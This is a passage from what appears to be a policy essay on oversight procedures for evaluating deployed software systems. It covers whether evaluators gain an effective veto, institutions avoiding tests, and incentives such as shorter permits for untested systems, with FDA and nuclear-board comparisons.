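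### Do evaluators get a veto?

Evaluators don't have a veto as long as a named person can override them, but they could get close to one by producing new findings whenever old ones are settled, because every dispute takes time. The procedure should therefore allow one round of challenges and one repetition per finding, and reopen a settled question only for new evidence. The FDA's record is reassuring here, since the agency departs from its committees' advice fairly often and still takes it seriously. The nuclear board's nearly perfect acceptance rate is harder to interpret. The department may have deferred too much, or found acceptance the easiest way to end an argument.

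### Will institutions stop looking?

The most serious worry is that institutions will commission fewer evaluations if the results have consequences. A police force can avoid having to explain a bad result by not testing its software. The FDA's drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021, according to Daval and colleagues. The agency may have had good reasons, such as easier cases or the pandemic, but an official who expects an unwelcome vote can also avoid it by not consulting the committee.

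The procedure reduces this temptation because the institution has to answer a finding but doesn't have to act on it. It should also penalize not testing. For example, an untested system could get permission for only three months, while a tested one gets a year, even if the test found faults, as long as the institution has dealt with them. The people who run the system shouldn't be the only ones who choose what to test. The hospital's patients could commission one evaluation a year from a fixed budget, and they would probably have asked about missed illnesses long before the staff did.
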